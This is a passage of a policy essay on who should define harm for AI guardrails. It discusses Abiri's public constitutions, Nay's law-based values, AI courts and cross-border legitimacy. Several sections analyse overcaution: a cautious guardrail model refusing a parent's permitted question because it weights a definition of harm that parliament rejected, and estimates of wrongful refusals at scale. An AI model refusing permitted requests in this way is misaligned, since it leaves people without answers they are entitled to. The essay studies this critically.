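Drafting a specification favours people with training and time. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes a way to involve everyone else. Each country would write a constitution for AI, and companies would have to use it in training every frontier model that operates there. Abiri wants this to replace the constitutions that companies write for themselves, such as Anthropic's. He compares Anthropic's constitution to Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions. He thinks the constitution and the board's decisions may be carefully reasoned, but that neither represents a community that governs itself.

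Abiri recommends an "hourglass" process. The state first teaches people about AI and then collects their proposals through hearings and online consultations. A small group of experts, policymakers and stakeholder representatives drafts the text, largely out of public view so that its members can bargain candidly. The public then debates the draft and ratifies it, perhaps in a referendum.

The few people who draft the definition of harm would have a lot of power. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how much a committee gains when voters can only accept or reject its proposal. Suppose definitions of harm range from 0, which counts nothing, to 10, which counts everything that upsets a child, and people prefer whichever option is closer to their own. If the median voter wants 4 and rejecting the draft leaves the country at 0, drafters who want 8 can propose 7.9 and win, because 7.9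 is slightly closer to 4 than 0 is. Letting people choose between two drafts, or vote on single clauses, would reduce this power.

A majority can also write its own conception of harm into the text. In June 2013 Russia's lower house voted 436 to 0 to ban "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations" among minors, partly by amending a law that protects children from harmful information. The harms the law covered included giving a child the idea that gay and straight relationships are socially equal. The text was public, and although Russian elections were not fair, nearly nine in ten people told a state-owned pollster they supported the ban. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2017 that the ban violated freedom of expression and discriminated against gay people.

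A guardrail that took H from this law would refuse to reassure a frightened gay teenager. Dong and colleagues intend the veto core to stop a majority from exploiting a cohesive minority, but it does little for very small groups. Such groups need rights that no vote can remove and a court willing to strike out a clause.

### Taking values from legislation

Developers could skip special votes and use the laws that countries already have. John Nay, a researcher who works on AI and law, argues for this in *Law Informs Code* (2022) on the grounds that people have authorised legislatures to settle their disagreements about values, and that statutes and court judgments record the results. Nay wants models to learn from these texts as information, whether or not anyone can enforce the law against them, and to learn the law's spirit as well as its letter. He thinks ethics cannot play the same role,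 because no one has the authority to choose an ethical theory for everybody. Humans would have to keep writing the law, since a model that helped write it would later learn values from itself.

Taking a model's values from law is more attractive than letting a company choose them, because a Swedish father who dislikes the smacking ban can at least vote for a party that would repeal it. But some laws are unjust. Until 1991, English law generally did not recognise that a husband could rape his wife, and a model that took its values from that law would have learned the same.

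Law is also an incomplete guide to harm, since lying to a friend and making a child cry are legal nearly everywhere. Unwritten expectations fill some of the gaps. Fuller, in a passage DBx (2021) quotes on the blog Cafe Hayek, held that governments must also respect justified expectations that arise from how they treat matters no announced rule covers. If the police have ignored some minor practice for decades, people may reasonably rely on that, but a model trained only on legislation will not learn about it.

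Laws also differ between countries, so the same question can have different legal answers in England and Scotland. Nay's proposal can handle this by using local law, but then someone has to decide which country's law applies.

Laws are also a poor guide to what legislators consider harmful, because they record what a state will punish. When the UK Parliament kept the defence of reasonable punishment in 2004, a member could have believed that smacking harms a child but that prosecuting the parent would harm the child more. Conversely, many American states forbid cutting hair for money without a licence, though an unlicensed haircut seldom harms anyone.

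Authority over one decision does not automatically carry over to another. A parliament that bans smacking authorises courts to convict people who hit children, but it does not authorise a company to refuse to describe smacking to people who ask. Describing an illegal act is often legal.

### An authorised text and its reader

Any legislature's words would reach the parent through a model. In the design from Bengio and colleagues, for example, humans would write H in ordinary language and the Predictor would interpret it. This mixed route could combine a public, authorised text with the fine distinctions that Austin admired.

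A text governs people only as somebody interprets it. Benjamin Hoadly, the bishop of Bangor, told King George I in a sermon in 1717 that whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law is the true lawgiver. A Predictor would have that power in practice if no one could overrule its reading, though nobody would grant it such authority on purpose.

Interpreting a rule takes more than knowing what its words usually mean. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, argued against Hart that interpreters should look for the aim of a whole provision. He imagined a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One passenger has fallen asleep upright at three in the morning while waiting for a late train. Another man has settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. A sensible judge would rather fine the second man, even though only the first is asleep, because the rule is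 meant to stop people from using the station as a hotel.

A good model could also work out what a clause is meant to achieve. But a clause against "harm to children" might be meant to keep them out of hospital or to let them grow up without violence, and the legislators who voted for it may have disagreed about which. If a judge chooses the wrong aim, the ruling can be appealed.

The Predictor's caution can even restore a definition of harm that lawmakers rejected. Suppose a parliament considers "any deliberate pain", rejects it, and enacts a clause about injury. In the earlier numerical example, a weight of about 0.6% on the pain reading was enough for a refusal. A Predictor trained on many pages that call smacking harmful might well assign a 1% probability to parliament having meant pain as well. It would then refuse to answer the parent because of the definition parliament rejected. To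 prevent this, parliament would have to state that pain alone does not count, and the Predictor would have to assign a probability above 99.4% to that being what parliament meant.

Someone has to be able to correct a model's reading of the constitution. Abiri proposes an AI court, where anyone who believes a system has violated the constitution could sue. The court would publish its rulings as precedents, and developers would train new models on them. A model could cite the precedents behind an answer, and a critic could reply that they don't fit the case or that the court got them wrong. Abiri concedes that courts will find it hard to review an opaque model's individual decisions, and that companies cannot constantly retrain released models. Many corrections would therefore wait for the next model.

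Corrections to a guardrail could take effect sooner, because the designers could add the court's rulings to the text that the Predictor reads with H. They would still have to check that its answers had changed. Sampling could partly test whether the guardrail meets Fuller's requirement that officials apply the rules as announced. If the court's staff examine 300 randomly chosen refusals and find that H justified all of them, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of refusals are wrongful. With ten million refusals a year, there could still be nearly 100,000 wrongful ones. The staff would need a separate sample of the replies that the guardrail let through to check for harmful ones.

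A model that reasoned better about morality would need fewer corrections. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest that a method centred on impartial deliberation could identify principles for AI and guide a model's own moral thinking. Abiri doubts that better reasoning alone can make a model's judgments legitimate, because a model can't take part as a member of the community in the public argument through which people come to accept a decision. If Abiri is right, even a model that reads H perfectly needs a human court, whose members can defend the reading to people who reject it.

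### Which public decides

Abiri would give every jurisdiction its own constitution, but he doesn't solve the problem of companies that work across borders. They may not want to adapt their models to each country, and small or poor countries can't easily force them to. A company will go to some trouble to keep its customers in the European Union, but it might leave Iceland rather than train a model for it.

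Local definitions cost much less if they go into H, because an operator could then run one Predictor everywhere, with a Swedish version of H in Sweden and a Texan version in Texas. The Swedish mother in Texas would come under the Texan rule, just as she comes under Texan traffic law when she drives there.

Letting each government define harm seems the fairest arrangement for harms that stay within a country, but it would also apply the Russian government's definition to Russian teenagers. A company that applies whatever a government sends it can't claim the consent of people who are unable to vote that government out. If the company refuses, a foreign business overrules a state. Refusing looks like the lesser wrong when the government's text attacks people's basic rights, though the company would need a public standard for deciding when to refuse. It could model that standard on the philosopher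 Allen Buchanan's test for recognising states, which asks whether a state protects basic human rights, including a minimum of democracy, whether it came to power without usurping a legitimate government, and whether it treats outsiders acceptably.

Other harms cross borders. If one country's lenient H releases the recipe for a virus, people everywhere may die, so they all have some claim to a say. Arash Abizadeh argues similarly that foreigners should help decide a country's border policy, because its border guards coerce them too. A world assembly of 1,000 people chosen at random would have a much better claim to decide about pandemics, where the danger is shared and people's conceptions of harm mostly agree, than about smacking. About 350 of its members would come from India and China and perhaps one from Sweden, and it might well overturn the smacking ban that Swedes have lived with since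 1979.

No such assembly exists, and the guardrails may be in use before one does. For bodies such as the World Trade Organization, Buchanan and Robert Keohane suggested a more modest standard. An institution should not contribute to grave injustice, should have no obviously better alternative, and should follow its own rules and procedures. A guardrail against catastrophes could meet that standard without a world vote.

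Some philosophers ask whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust, and the democratic process is failing. AI companies would find this argument convenient, but estimates of the risk of rare AI catastrophes are still much too uncertain to count as robust evidence.

People could vote on who belongs to the deciding public, but someone would first have to choose the voters. An alternative is to start from what each person has at stake. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's work, draws on John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Broome thought a lottery could do this when not everyone's claim can be met. But a guardrail that drew lots between conceptions of harm would answer some parents and refuse others who had asked the same question,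 and Fuller would probably not have called that a rule. Giving more votes to people with more at stake would avoid this problem. In the case of smacking, the four-year-old has the most at stake and would get the most votes, but in most countries her parents would cast them for her.
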